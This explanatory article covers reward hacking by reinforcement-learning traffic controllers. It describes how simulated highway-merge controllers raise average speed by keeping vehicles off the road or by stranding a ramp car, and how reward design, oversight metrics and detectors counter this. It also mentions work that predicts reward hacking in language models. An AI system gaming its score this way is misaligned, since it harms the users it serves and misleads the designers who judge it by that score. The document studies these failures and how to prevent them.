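# How learned controllers game their metrics, and how objective design prevents it

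## Learned controllers and the scores they are given

A learned controller is a policy, usually a neural network, that operates a system and was trained by reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning that works by trial and error. Engineers have used such controllers to drive cars, time traffic signals and schedule jobs on shared computers. Training needs a score to maximise, and a controller can sometimes raise its score in a way that leaves the system's users no better off, or worse off. This is metric gaming, which researchers call reward hacking when the exploited score is the one used in training.

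Most training takes place in simulators, since a half-trained controller drives badly. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes controllers that learned in simulation and then ran in a highway test with 100 automated vehicles. The test was, as of 2023, the largest field test of automated vehicles meant to smooth traffic.

### Training by trial and error

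In *Scalable Multiagent Driving Policies For Reducing Traffic Congestion*, Cui, Macke and colleagues (2021) trained controllers to reduce congestion on a simulated highway with an on-ramp. The highway runs for 600 metres before the junction, the ramp for 200, and the joined road for another 100. Each hour, 2,000 vehicles are due to enter on the highway and 200 on the ramp. One highway vehicle in ten is automated, and simulated humans drive the rest. Vehicles merging from the ramp make those behind them brake, and the braking travels backwards as a wave of stop-and-go traffic.

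Every half-second the controller receives an observation, which consists of five numbers for each of up to five automated cars: the car's own speed, the speeds of the vehicles directly ahead and behind, and the gaps to both. It responds with an action, here one acceleration for each of those cars. The simulator then moves all the traffic forward by half a second, and the training software computes a single number, the reward. This could be the average speed of all vehicles on the road, or the number of vehicles that left the road during the step. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. It does this by giving each possible action a probability, and this randomness leads the controller to try different actions during training. An episode lasts 2,000 steps, a little under 17 minutes of simulated traffic, in which about 610 vehicles are due to arrive.

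Training aims at the total reward over an episode, called the return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps. The discount factor γ, which is above 0 and at most 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.999, a reward 700 steps away counts about half as much as an immediate one.

The network starts with arbitrary weights and accelerates and brakes more or less at random. After some episodes, the training algorithm adjusts the weights, written θ, by the rule θ ← θ + α∇J(θ), where J is the expected return, ∇J is the direction of change in the weights that increases J fastest, and α sets the size of the step. In the simplest version, which Jang and colleagues set out, the algorithm estimates that direction by multiplying the change in weights that would make an action more likely by the return that followed the action. Actions that came before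 high returns therefore become more likely. Proximal Policy Optimization, the variant used in both the highway test and the simulated merge, also keeps each new policy close to the last one, so that one batch of unusual episodes cannot ruin it. No engineer supplies an example of good merging, so the reward is the only guidance.

### Reward, metric and true objective

The reward is what training maximises. The metric is the number people use to judge the finished controller. The true objective is what the designers want from the road, such as short journeys for everyone who sets out. The three are easy to confuse because people casually describe each of them as "reducing congestion".

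At the merge, the training reward, the metric and journey time are three different quantities. The merge is one of a set of standard problems that Vinitsky, Kreidieh and colleagues (2018) released in *Benchmarks for reinforcement learning in mixed-autonomy traffic* so that research groups could compare their methods. The reward is higher the closer all vehicles come to a desired speed, with a deduction when an automated car follows too closely. The metric is average speed. In *Autonomous vehicles for social good*, a plain-language account of the benchmarks, Vinitsky (2019) calls the training scores "proxy rewards" and grades the finished controllers separately, by average speed at the merge, average delay per vehicle on a grid of traffic lights, and vehicles per hour through a model of the Bay Bridge bottleneck.

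A proxy reward stands in for the true objective because it is easier to measure or to learn from. Grading policies by a separate metric exposes some bad proxies, but that metric must also be sound. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) treat a metric as a function that scores every policy and so ranks them all. A different metric generally ranks them differently and puts a different policy at the top. They write that a perfect optimiser is "only as good as the performance metric it is optimizing".

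One reason to use a proxy is that the true quantity can only be measured late. Much of the value of a drive depends on whether the car reached its destination, and after minutes or hours of driving it is hard to work out which of thousands of small actions deserve the credit. Rewarding departures from the merge has a mild form of this problem. At most steps no vehicle leaves, so the reward is zero, and the well-timed braking that let a vehicle through happened many steps before the reward. A proxy such as average speed provides feedback at every step.

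Noise in the reward can also make the effect of a good action hard to detect. Cui and colleagues worked with a model of Interstate 696 in Michigan that was more than eight kilometres long and carried hundreds of vehicles. The controller's important actions happen near the junction, but the reward depends on every vehicle on the road, and most of them speed up or slow down for reasons that have little to do with the controller.

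Some true objectives are also expensive or nearly impossible to measure. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) gives the example of a recommender system meant to improve its users' well-being, where engineers measure clicks or viewing time instead. In its traffic example, a city monitors speeds only on highways because monitoring every road costs too much, and this pushes congestion onto local streets.

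Designers also add rewards for behaviour that usually accompanies good results, a practice called reward shaping. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving and judged that 13 did this, for example by rewarding cars for staying near the centre of the lane or penalising them for changing lanes. But a lane-change penalty also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Standard textbooks advise rewarding outcomes and leaving the means to the learner. This is good advice, but it can make learning slow, for the reasons above, and outcome measures can have loopholes too.

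A designer can at least monitor quantities that the reward leaves out. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a standing document for this purpose and illustrates it with a fictional deployment at a freeway exit in Oakland, California. The reward covers speed and following distance. Separate "oversight metrics" include the number of vehicles leaving the area per hour and the longest time any vehicle spent there. In the example, operators learn from citizens' complaints that the controller has been slowing diesel vehicles. The longest time is worth recording because an average can hide one vehicle's long delay.

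### The simulated road

Most of the traffic experiments run on SUMO (Simulation of Urban MObility), a free simulator that the German Aerospace Center first released in 2001. SUMO is microscopic, meaning that it moves each vehicle individually instead of treating traffic as a fluid. *Flow* (Wu, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2017) is a framework that connects SUMO to reinforcement-learning software. Researchers define a problem in Flow by specifying a road layout, vehicles, rules for driving them, the information each controller receives, starting positions, and metrics. Flow computes the reward from the metrics, so a flaw in a metric can directly affect training.

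The human drivers in these simulations follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a car-following formula. It sets a vehicle's acceleration from its speed v, the gap s to the vehicle ahead, and the rate Δv at which it is closing that gap:

acceleration = a · [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²]

s* = s₀ + max(0, vT + vΔv / (2√(ab)))

In the first line, the driver accelerates towards a preferred speed v₀ but holds back as the actual gap shrinks towards the desired gap s*. In the second line, the desired gap grows with speed, and grows further when the driver is closing on the vehicle ahead. Wu and colleagues set v₀ to 30 metres per second, the time gap T to 1 second, the minimum gap s₀ to 2 metres, the acceleration a to 1 metre per second squared, the comfortable braking b to 1.5 metres per second squared, and δ to 4. With these values, a driver at 10 metres per second behind another at the same speed wants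 a gap of 12 metres. If the gap is 24 metres, the driver accelerates gently, at about 0.7 metres per second squared. If the vehicle ahead is standing still at that distance, the desired gap grows to about 53 metres and the driver brakes hard, at nearly 4 metres per second squared. Adding small random disturbances to the formula is enough to set off the stop-and-go waves seen on real roads.

Wu and colleagues simulated a closed, single-lane ring road with 22 vehicles, one of them automated. They rewarded high average speed and penalized harsh acceleration, and the automated car learned to remove traffic waves almost completely. The closed layout helps ensure that this improvement is real. The same 22 vehicles are always on the ring, so the controller cannot change which vehicles are averaged. It also cannot gain by stopping its own car, because on a single lane the vehicles behind would have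 to stop too.

Vehicles enter and leave an open road network during a simulation. According to the SUMO documentation, a vehicle enters only if it would not overlap another vehicle or its minimum gap, if it and any vehicle behind it would have a safe following distance, and if it could still brake for junctions and stops on its route. Otherwise the simulator holds it in a queue outside the road, tries again at later steps, and records the wait as a departure delay. An optional setting discards vehicles that have waited longer than a chosen limit, so they never make the trip.

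The number of vehicles that enter is therefore often lower than the number scheduled, and the controller has some influence over the difference. Cui and colleagues point out that an automated car that slows down just after entering leaves no room for the vehicles due behind it. They note that if inflow were constant, average speed, outflow (the number of vehicles leaving per hour) and average delay would all rank policies in the same order. On an open road inflow varies, so these measures can rank policies differently.

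### Three ways to raise an average

The average-speed metric at the merge is

average speed = (1/T) · Σₜ [(sum of the speeds of all vehicles on the road at step t) / nₜ]

where T now stands for the number of steps and nₜ for the number of vehicles on the road at step t. An average is a sum over those counted, divided by how many there are. A controller can raise it by serving people better, by changing who is counted, or by sacrificing a few for the many.

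In an example with invented figures, five vehicles are due to enter a 600-metre road at the same moment. In ordinary traffic, each drives at 10 metres per second. A controller might bring all five up to 12 by smoothing their driving. It could also keep two outside for two minutes so that the other three have a clear road and drive at 15, then let the two follow at 15. Or it could let all five in and stop one for five minutes while the other four drive at 15. The example ignores the space the vehicles need, but the same arithmetic applies generally.

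| What the controller does | Speeds counted at first (m/s) | Average speed at first (m/s) | Mean journey time, including any wait to enter (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 60 |
| Serves everyone better | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 12 | 50 |
| Keeps two vehicles outside | 15, 15, 15 | 15 | 88 |
| Stops one vehicle | 15, 15, 15, 15, 0 | 12 | 100 |

Keeping vehicles outside gives the best score but lengthens the mean journey by almost half. This is exclusion, which means gaming a metric by keeping vehicles or tasks out of the set it counts. If the two waiting vehicles had been counted at zero speed, the average would have been 45/5 = 9, below that of ordinary traffic. Stopping one vehicle is stranding, which means sacrificing a few counted vehicles or tasks so that the many others raise the average. It scores 12, the same as the controller that helped everyone,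 so the two can't be distinguished by the average alone.

Excluding a vehicle can raise the average speed even if the others gain very little. If all vehicles are equally fast, any gain for those on the road raises the average, and if the excluded vehicle is a slow one, the average rises even when no other vehicle speeds up. Stranding one of n vehicles travelling at speed v raises the average only if each of the others gains more than v/(n − 1). This threshold falls as the number of vehicles grows, so at 10 metres per second it is 2.5 metres per second for five vehicles but about 0.2 for fifty. Because speed cannot fall below zero, a stopped car lowers the average by only a limited amount at each step, while its passengers' delay grows for as long as it stands there.

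Cui and colleagues found exclusion in simulated merges, and Pan and colleagues found stranding. Scores that are not averages can have the same problem. Vinitsky notes that completely blocking one lane of the bottleneck can greatly increase the number of vehicles getting through, while leaving the drivers in that lane worse off.

None of this requires intent. Early in training, an automated car happens to brake just after entering. The vehicles due behind it stay outside, those ahead have more room, the average rises, and the update makes that braking slightly more likely. The update rule uses the action and the return, but no information about why the return was high. Human selection can then reinforce the behaviour. Cui and colleagues, following ordinary practice, trained each controller three times and kept the policy with the highest return. The controller at their merge could not have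 been deliberately holding vehicles in the queue, because its observations cover only the automated cars on the road and their immediate neighbours, not the vehicles waiting to enter.

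## Raising average speed by keeping vehicles off the road

Vinitsky listed average speed among the metrics that "genuinely affect congestion" when he presented the merge benchmark in 2019. He described automated cars opening gaps as they approach the on-ramp, so that a vehicle can merge without forcing those behind it to brake hard. Two years later, Cui and colleagues trained a controller to maximize average speed. It reached the highest average speed in their comparison, with far fewer vehicles on the road.

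### What the formula leaves out

The benchmark's metric averages the speeds of the nₜ vehicles on the road at each step t, so it leaves vehicles waiting outside the entrance out of both the sum and the count. If mₜ vehicles were waiting and the formula included them at zero speed, the average at that step would be multiplied by nₜ/(nₜ + mₜ). With 20 vehicles on the road and 60 waiting, the reported average is four times the average over all 80.

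This would matter less if the controller had no influence over the queue, or if thinning the traffic brought no benefit. In steady traffic, the number of vehicles on a road equals the rate at which they pass through multiplied by the time each one spends there. Rearranging gives

average speed ≈ (vehicles through per second × length of road) / vehicles on the road

A controller can therefore raise average speed by getting more vehicles through or by having fewer on the road at once. Average speed rises even when traffic flow falls, as long as the number of vehicles on the road falls by a larger proportion.

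The reward functions in the source code of Flow have the same gap. The one for average speed takes the mean over the vehicles currently in the network. It returns zero when the road is empty, so a controller gains nothing by shutting everyone out, but it can still gain by letting in only a few. Another function, `min_delay`, carries the description "encourage minimization of total delay". It adds up (v_top − v)/v_top for the vehicles present, where v_top is the highest speed limit in the network, and turns the total into a score between 0 and 1. With n vehicles present, that score is

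[n − Σ (v_top − v)/v_top] / n = (mean speed) / v_top

A designer who chose this function to reduce delay would in effect be training the controller on average speed, and the time vehicles spend waiting to enter the road would not count as delay.

Flow's developers anticipated some gaming. Another function penalises every vehicle moving slower than 0.3 metres per second, to discourage the learner from "gamifying a network" by bringing it nearly to a standstill. This penalty also applies only to vehicles on the road. A car that holds up the entrance can avoid the penalty by moving at half a metre per second, and the vehicles waiting outside behind it are not penalised.

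### How one car closes the entrance

On the highway at the merge, a vehicle is due every 1.8 seconds on average, and every tenth one is automated. A car that enters at 20 metres per second and holds that speed is 36 metres along when the next vehicle is due. A car moving at 5 metres per second covers only 9 metres in that time, and its own length takes up about half of that. The next vehicle then has no safe space to enter and has to wait in the queue.

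If one vehicle fails to enter a stretch of road, SUMO by default doesn't try to insert any others there for the rest of that step. The first waiting vehicle therefore holds up all those behind it, and another joins the queue every 1.8 seconds. The vehicles ahead of the slow automated car drive on with no traffic close behind them. When a vehicle merges from the ramp, it meets sparser traffic, so fewer drivers have to brake and the stop-and-go wave is weaker or doesn't form. Once the automated car speeds up, it also has a clear road.

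The slow car lowers the average speed while it crawls, but it crawls for only a few seconds near the entrance, and the gap it creates lets other vehicles drive faster all the way to the exit. Cui and colleagues describe the exploit as blocking incoming vehicles until those already inside have room to reach maximum speed.

### What happened at the merge

At the 700-metre merge, one central policy controlled up to five automated cars, taking them on in the order they entered. The policy was a small neural network with hidden layers of 100, 50 and 25 units. Training with Proximal Policy Optimization ran for 500 rounds of 20 episodes each, or nearly four months of simulated traffic.

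Cui and colleagues compared the benchmark's own reward, which they call the original Flow reward, with two others, outflow and average speed. The average-speed reward is the mean speed of the vehicles on the road divided by the maximum speed. Summed over an episode, it equals the benchmark's metric apart from a constant, so training with this reward directly optimized the metric. For each reward, they ran the best of three trained policies through 100 simulations with a fixed set of random seeds, which vary the arrival times. They did the same for traffic with only human drivers.

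| Reward used in training | Inflow (vehicles per hour) | Outflow (vehicles per hour) | Average speed (m/s) | Vehicles still outside after 1,000 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (human driving) | 1,725 | 1,558 | 7.27 | 132 |
| Original Flow reward | 1,769 | 1,725 | 18.95 | 120 |
| Average speed | 1,408 | 1,379 | 19.34 | 220 |
| Outflow | 1,865 | 1,804 | 16.21 | 93 |

The last column follows from the inflows. The highway and ramp together should receive 2,200 vehicles per hour, or 611 in a 1,000-second episode. At 1,408 per hour, 391 vehicles enter, which leaves 220 off the road.

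This conversion is valid only if the published rates cover the whole episode. Cui and colleagues define outflow as an average over all the steps of the episode, and their results for the long Interstate 696 model are consistent with that definition. A vehicle there needs more than eight minutes to drive the 8.2 kilometres at the average speed of human traffic, so few vehicles can leave during the first half of the episode, and the reported outflow is little more than half of that at the short merge. This delay would not have lowered a rate measured only late in the episode, once vehicles were reaching the end steadily.

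The controller trained on average speed had the highest speed in the table and the lowest inflow and outflow. Its vehicles travelled more than two and a half times as fast as human-driven ones, but 18% fewer entered the road and 11% fewer left it. Cui and colleagues found both reductions statistically significant (p < 0.001). Multiplying inflow by crossing time gives a rough estimate of how many vehicles were on the road at once. Human-driven vehicles took about 96 seconds to cover the 700 metres, so there were about 46 on the road at a time. With the speed-trained controller, the crossing took 36 seconds and there were about 14.

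Some vehicles would have been left outside even without gaming. Under human driving, 132 were still waiting because congestion from the junction reached 600 metres back to the entrance. On I-696, where the entrance is more than three kilometres from the junction, nearly all of the same demand got in. Only the excess over other ways of running the road can be attributed to the speed-trained controller, which left 88 more vehicles outside than human driving did and 127 more than the outflow-trained controller did. Most of those waiting must have been highway traffic, since only about 56 vehicles were due on the ramp in the whole episode.

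The controller trained on the original Flow reward already reached 18.95 metres per second. The one trained on average speed was only 0.39 metres per second faster, about 2%, and kept 100 more vehicles off the road. The average-speed reward had no penalty for this, so even a small gain in speed was enough to favour keeping them off.

Counting the waiting vehicles reverses the ranking. Average speed is then the total distance driven divided by the total time spent driving or waiting. If each queue grew steadily from zero to its final length and every vehicle that entered drove the full 700 metres, that average is about 2.2 metres per second for the speed-trained controller, 3.0 for human driving, 4.4 for the controller trained on the original Flow reward, and 5.3 for the one trained on outflow. These are estimates from published averages, but the gaps between them are wide, and ranking by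 outflow gives the same order.

Holding vehicles back can improve traffic flow. A jammed bottleneck passes fewer vehicles than a free-flowing one, so a short wait upstream lets more people through overall. In the Bay Bridge benchmark, Vinitsky reports, automated cars learned to control how quickly vehicles entered the narrowest part of the road, and throughput rose by 35%. Engineers do something similar with traffic lights on motorway ramps. The speed-trained controller was not metering in this useful sense, because outflow fell below that of uncontrolled human traffic and the queue outside was longer.

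The confidence intervals are narrow, at about ±3 vehicles per hour for the speed-trained controller's inflow and outflow and ±0.02 metres per second for its speed. They describe how one chosen policy behaves when arrival times vary, so they don't cover variation between training runs. If only one run in three had learned to exclude vehicles, choosing the run with the highest return could have selected that one. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary training can produce exclusion, but not how often it does.

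### Why the original Flow reward did not cut inflow

The original Flow reward also depends on speed, and it also covers only the vehicles on the road. Yet the controller trained on it let in slightly more vehicles than entered under human driving. Its formula is

reward = max(‖V_d·1‖ − ‖V_d·1 − v‖, 0) / ‖V_d·1‖ − α · Σ max(h_max − hᵢ, 0)

V_d is the desired speed, v is the list of all vehicles' speeds, and 1 is a list of ones of the same length. The double bars denote a vector's magnitude, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In the last term, hᵢ is the gap in front of automated car i, h_max is the gap the designers want, and α weights the penalty.

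For n vehicles the fraction simplifies to 1 − (root-mean-square shortfall from the desired speed V_d)/V_d, or zero if that is negative. Average speed as a fraction of V_d is 1 − (mean shortfall)/V_d, as long as nobody exceeds V_d. The number of vehicles cancels out in both, so neither penalizes leaving a vehicle outside. The first squares each shortfall, so one very slow vehicle lowers it more than it lowers the second.

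If nine of ten vehicles drive at the desired speed of 20 metres per second and one slows to 5 near the entrance, the mean shortfall is 1.5 metres per second, and the average-speed reward falls from 1 to 0.925. The root-mean-square shortfall is 15/√10, or about 4.7, so the Flow reward falls to about 0.76. Blocking the entrance with a slow car therefore lowers the Flow reward by roughly three times as much, while the later benefit of having all the vehicles move near the desired speed is about the same under both rewards.

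The reward also peaks when every vehicle drives at the desired speed, V_d. Emptying the road further then brings no gain, and driving faster than V_d lowers the reward. A reward based on average speed would keep rising until vehicles reached their maximum speed.

The penalty for short gaps probably doesn't explain the difference. A car that slows down after entering lengthens the gap ahead of it, which reduces its penalty. The penalty is summed over the automated cars on the road, so keeping some of them out also reduces the total, and if anything this term favours doing so.

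Cui and colleagues did not vary the parts of the reward separately, so the explanation based on the squaring and the ceiling remains a conjecture. Chance may also explain the result. Training makes small changes to whatever the policy already does, so a run that happens to learn good merging early may never try blocking the entrance for long enough to benefit from it. In either case, the original Flow reward made exclusion less attractive or less likely at this merge but did not penalize it.

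### The same pattern without the same incentive

Cui and colleagues also trained controllers for the I-696 model, with the same demand. The model has 3.1 kilometres of highway before the junction and 5.1 after it. Some controllers could command up to 30 automated cars anywhere on the road. Others could command automated cars only within a window around the junction, roughly the size of the short merge, and outside it these cars drove like humans. Some of the windowed controllers were trained on I-696 itself, and others were transferred from the short merge without further training.

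| Controller on I-696 | Reward | Inflow (vehicles per hour) | Outflow (vehicles per hour) | Average speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human driving | None | 2,185 | 937 | 16.27 |
| Whole road | Outflow | 562 | 367 | 19.57 |
| Whole road | Original Flow | 1,165 | 638 | 14.95 |
| Window, trained on I-696 | Outflow | 2,179 | 1,013 | 16.99 |
| Window, trained on I-696 | Original Flow | 2,181 | 923 | 15.98 |
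| Window, moved from short merge | Outflow | 2,171 | 1,017 | 17.05 |
| Window, moved from short merge | Original Flow | 2,182 | 928 | 16.09 |

The whole-road controller trained on outflow failed to learn its task. Its reward was the number of vehicles leaving the road, and it scored 61% below human driving on that measure. Only 156 of the 611 vehicles due got in, and those on the road had the highest average speed in the table. On inflow and speed alone, it resembles the speed-trained controller at the short merge, which raised average speed by keeping vehicles out. But a vehicle that never enters can never leave, so the vehicles it kept out could not count toward its reward.

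Besides the noise in the reward described earlier, Cui and colleagues give two reasons why training on the whole road is hard. The number of possible joint actions grows exponentially with the number of controlled cars, and the effects of an action arrive late. Their published settings suggest that the delay was severe. The discount factor for these controllers was 0.99 per half-second step. At the short merge, a vehicle leaves about 80 steps after it is admitted, so its departure still counts for nearly half as much as an immediate one. On I-696, at the speed of human traffic, a vehicle leaves after about 1,000 steps, and the fraction falls to 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. Even at 30 metres per second, it would be only 0.004.

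The rewards in an episode add up to its outflow, but training maximised a discounted sum that gave almost no weight to letting a vehicle in. If an automated car happened to obstruct the entrance early in training, the updates would have done very little to correct it. No experiment isolated this effect, but it would explain how a controller could keep three-quarters of the traffic outside without being rewarded for it.

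Low inflow combined with high speed is therefore a warning sign with at least two possible causes, which a designer can tell apart by checking how the controller did on the score it was trained on. At the short merge, the speed-trained controller had the highest average speed of any controller while fewer vehicles got through, so a designer would change the reward. On I-696, the outflow-trained controller had the lowest outflow of any controller, so a designer would change the training method instead.

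It is not certain which reward the "original Flow" rows on I-696 represent. The documentation of MITC Project, the code behind the experiments, labels their files "AvgVel", the same label it uses for the average-speed reward at the short merge. Whichever reward was used, inflow was low under the whole-road controller, and traffic was slower than with human drivers. Keeping vehicles out did not raise speed, so this row is better evidence of poor learning than of gaming.

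The windowed controllers let in almost exactly as many vehicles as human driving did, whichever reward they had learned from. Cui and colleagues introduced the window to make learning manageable, but it also prevented the controllers from keeping vehicles off the road. The automated cars near the entrance drove like humans, and the controlled ones were more than two kilometres further on, so a queue behind them would form on the simulated road and its low speeds would count in the average. Limiting a controller to part of the road doesn't fix the metric, though. If the simulated road began just before the junction, the same queue would soon reach the entrance, and the vehicles waiting outside would not be counted.

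### Later work on the finding

Later traffic researchers have accepted the result and designed their studies to account for it. In *Learning a Robust Multiagent Driving Policy for Traffic Congestion Reduction*, Zhang, Macke and colleagues trained 30 policies for a similar merge under different levels of traffic and different shares of automated cars. They judged every policy by both outflow and average speed, because a congested road and a free-flowing one can have the same outflow. Their best policy improved on human traffic with as few as 1% of the vehicles automated. Reporting outflow as well as speed would have exposed a controller that gained speed by turning vehicles away. But none of the 30 policies was trained on average speed alone, so the study did not test whether the exploit would recur.

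Veksler, Hornstein and colleagues (2024), in *Highway Congestion Reduction through Reinforcement Learning Based Eulerian Headway Control*, simulated a much busier setting, a two-kilometre stretch of Interstate 24 in Tennessee with four lanes and an on-ramp. Citing Cui and colleagues, they take it as established that a controller can raise average speed by delaying entry, without being penalized for the congestion upstream. They instead used a speed metric that counts the time a vehicle spends waiting to enter. They did not train a controller on average speed for comparison.

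Neither study is an independent check, because Daniel Urieli of General Motors is an author of both and of the original experiment. The measured evidence for exclusion at a highway merge therefore comes from one comparison, with one selected controller per reward and one level of demand. That demand was more than any of the controllers let in. In lighter traffic, the gain from exclusion would probably be smaller, because there would be less congestion to avoid and vehicles held at the entrance would soon find room. No replication is needed to show that the loophole exists, since the formula omits waiting vehicles at any level of traffic. But one set of runs can't establish how often training finds the loophole or how much traffic the controller then turns away.

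## Raising average speed by stranding a few vehicles

A controller can raise average speed by stranding a few vehicles, even when the metric counts every vehicle on the road. Pan and colleagues found this at a simulated merge in 2022. Researchers had already collected many examples of reward hacking, but Pan and colleagues were the first to study it systematically. They built environments with deliberately flawed rewards and varied how capable the learner was.

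Their merge simulation runs on Flow, like the one Cui and colleagues used. The proxy reward is the mean velocity of all cars, and the true objective is a short mean commute. Small networks trained on the proxy merge the automated car from the ramp onto the highway, and the highway cars slow down a little to make room. Larger networks stop that car on the ramp, so the highway cars never have to slow down. Mean velocity rises because the highway cars greatly outnumber the ramp cars, but mean commute time also rises because the people in the stopped car never arrive.

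### A stopped car that counts as zero

The stopped car counts toward the average at zero speed, unlike the vehicles waiting outside in the exclusion experiment. The average still rises because the other vehicles together gain more speed than the stopped car loses.

Suppose that twenty highway cars and one ramp car all drive at 10 metres per second over 600 metres, so each journey takes 60 seconds. The controller then stops the ramp car, and the other twenty speed up to 12 metres per second. After 600 seconds,

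mean speed with all 21 on the road = (20 × 12 + 0) / 21 ≈ 11.4 m/s

mean time = (20 × 50 + 600) / 21 ≈ 76 s

The score has improved by 14%, but the mean time has risen by more than a quarter. The mean time keeps rising until the episode ends, because the stopped car is still waiting. It reaches 95 seconds after 1,000 seconds and 219 seconds after an hour. In an episode shorter than 260 seconds, it would be below the original 60 seconds, so a designer who measured time only up to the end of the episode would conclude that stranding the car had improved the true objective.

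These figures cover only the first 21 cars. On an open road, more highway cars follow and also benefit. If 240 of them pass in 600 seconds and each saves 10 seconds, they save 2,400 seconds in total, while a single stranded car loses 540. The mean commute time over all cars would fall, so minimising it can also favour stranding one car if enough others gain.

On a real ramp, though, other cars arrive behind the stopped one. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes this at the same merge. The automated car stops on the ramp, the cars behind it cannot pass, and their commute times grow without limit. If one ramp car arrives every 50 seconds in the example, twelve have arrived after 600 seconds and have waited 325 seconds on average. The mean over all cars is about 63 seconds at that point, with 252 cars counted, and about 77 seconds after 1,200 seconds.

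The queue on the ramp also lowers the average speed. With twenty highway cars moving at 12 metres per second, three stopped cars give an average of 10.4, and four bring it back to 10. The exploit therefore raises the average only while the queue is short, unless the highway cars gain more speed than they do here. A controller could keep the queue short by stopping its car near the start of the ramp. The queue behind it would soon reach the edge of the simulated road, and later arrivals would wait outside, uncounted. On an open road network, stranding can thus lead to exclusion, which limits how much the queue lowers the average.

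### Four flawed traffic rewards

Pan and colleagues distinguish three kinds of flawed reward. A misweighting contains the right components but gives them the wrong relative importance. An ontological misspecification uses a different quantity to capture the same idea, as when velocity replaces commute time. A scope misspecification measures the right kind of quantity over too small an area or too short a period.

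They tested four such flaws in traffic. The table shows whether the true reward fell as they made the learner more capable.

| Kind of flaw | Proxy reward | Did the true reward fall? |
|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | Penalises acceleration too little | No |
| Misweighting | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes |
| Ontological | Uses mean velocity in place of mean commute time | Yes |
| Scope | Monitors velocity only near the merge | Yes |

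The harmless case shows that a wrong reward does not always produce bad behaviour. Harsh driving sets off stop-and-go waves that lengthen commutes, so training a controller for short commutes favours smooth driving even when the explicit penalty for harsh driving is too small. This probably explains the result, though the experiment did not isolate the effect. A mean-velocity reward has no similar built-in penalty for stopping the ramp car.

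Monitoring speed only near the merge gives the controller a second boundary to exploit, in the middle of the road. In the example, the average is 11.4 metres per second if the stranded car stands inside the monitored area, but rises to 12 if the car stops a little further back, where it is left out of the average. The controller could also hold highway cars upstream of the monitored area so that the few inside it drive fast. The simulator has already admitted all these vehicles, so a metric covering the whole road would include them.

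The same incentive appears when each part of a network has its own reward. *Joint Dynamic Lane Reversal and Variable Speed Limit Control* (2026) describes a controller that can close one direction of a road, which pushes vehicles onto other roads. Fewer vehicles then accumulate delay on the closed road, so its reward can rise while traffic across the network gets worse.

The designers therefore give each road a weighted mix of its own reward, the average reward of neighbouring roads and the average for the whole network. In their experiments, the weights are 0, 0.3 and 0.7 respectively. The network average covers 60 roads, so a road's own result makes up only about 1% of the reward it receives. Most of the harm a road does by shedding traffic now counts against its own reward.

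### Network size, finer control and sudden change

Pan and colleagues increased the learner's capability in several ways, and at the merge they did so by varying the width and depth of the policy network. As the networks grew, proxy reward tended to rise and true reward tended to fall.

Another traffic experiment kept the network size fixed and varied how precisely the network could control acceleration. Each acceleration was rounded to the nearest multiple of a chosen step, so a smaller step allowed finer control. As control became finer, the proxy reward stayed roughly constant while the true reward fell. A designer who watched only the proxy would have had no reason to prefer the coarser controller, although it served drivers better.

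At some network size, the policy at the merge switched from merging to stopping, and the true reward dropped sharply. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition, a physics term for abrupt changes such as freezing, which they use for a threshold of capability at which behaviour changes qualitatively. All three of the traffic flaws that lowered the true reward produced a phase transition.

The change may be abrupt because of how a merging car affects the traffic behind it. A car that joins the highway at 10 metres per second makes the drivers behind it brake a little. If it joins at 3, they have to brake hard. If it never joins, they don't brake at all. Mean speed can therefore be high when the car merges well or when it stops completely, and lower for anything in between. Training by small steps would tend to keep a policy near whichever of these two behaviours it had already reached,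 and a modest change in the network could determine which one it reached.

The role of larger networks is less clear. Standing still is about the simplest behaviour a network can produce, so the small networks could probably have represented it. The larger ones may have been better at learning it, or at stopping the ramp car while driving other automated cars normally.

The switch to stranding cars can be sudden, so a designer who tested only small networks would see ramp cars merging and have little reason to expect a larger network to strand them. Monitoring the proxy would not help much either, because in the 21-car example it rises by only 14% when a driver who would have finished in a minute never finishes. Pan and colleagues therefore proposed detectors that compare a new policy's behaviour with that of a trusted one.

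More recent work on language models suggests that the onset of gaming is partly predictable. *SimHack* (2026) learns how reward hacking developed in a set of reference runs and simulates when it will appear in a new one. The predictions carried over to different model sizes, learning rates, orders of training prompts and numbers of sampled attempts. The method is meant for comparing the risks of training recipes, and does not reproduce every detail of a full run. It also needs reference runs to learn from, and a traffic engineer whose small networks have never stranded a vehicle has no examples that show when stranding begins.

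### Whether speed was a reasonable proxy

Reward hacking is most troubling when the proxy looked sensible beforehand. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between proxy and true reward in their environments and found it negative only at the merge, where mean velocity replaced commute time. Higher mean velocity there tended to come with longer commutes. A designer who had measured this before training would have had grounds to reject the proxy.

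Laidlaw and colleagues, however, found a positive correlation at the same merge when the automated cars drove like humans. Both results can hold because a correlation depends on the behaviour in the sample. Human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on a ramp, and while everyone keeps moving, speed is a fair measure of commute time. The relationship can reverse once the sample includes cars that stay stopped on the ramp so that others can drive faster.

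The proxy that a trained controller later exploited would therefore have passed a check on ordinary traffic. Such a check can still catch a proxy that is bad from the start. But the designer also needs to know how the two quantities relate under behaviour that no human driver has shown, which ordinary traffic data do not include.

### How far capability makes gaming worse

Pan and colleagues tested nine flawed rewards across their four environments. The true reward fell in five cases, four of them with a phase transition. These results show that greater capability can make gaming worse, but not how often this happens in control systems generally, because the researchers chose the environments and wrote the flaws themselves.

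Network size is also an imperfect measure of capability, because changing it affects training as well as what the finished policy can do. Training settings that work well for one size may work poorly for another. A threshold estimated from a limited number of trained policies could shift with different random seeds or training settings.

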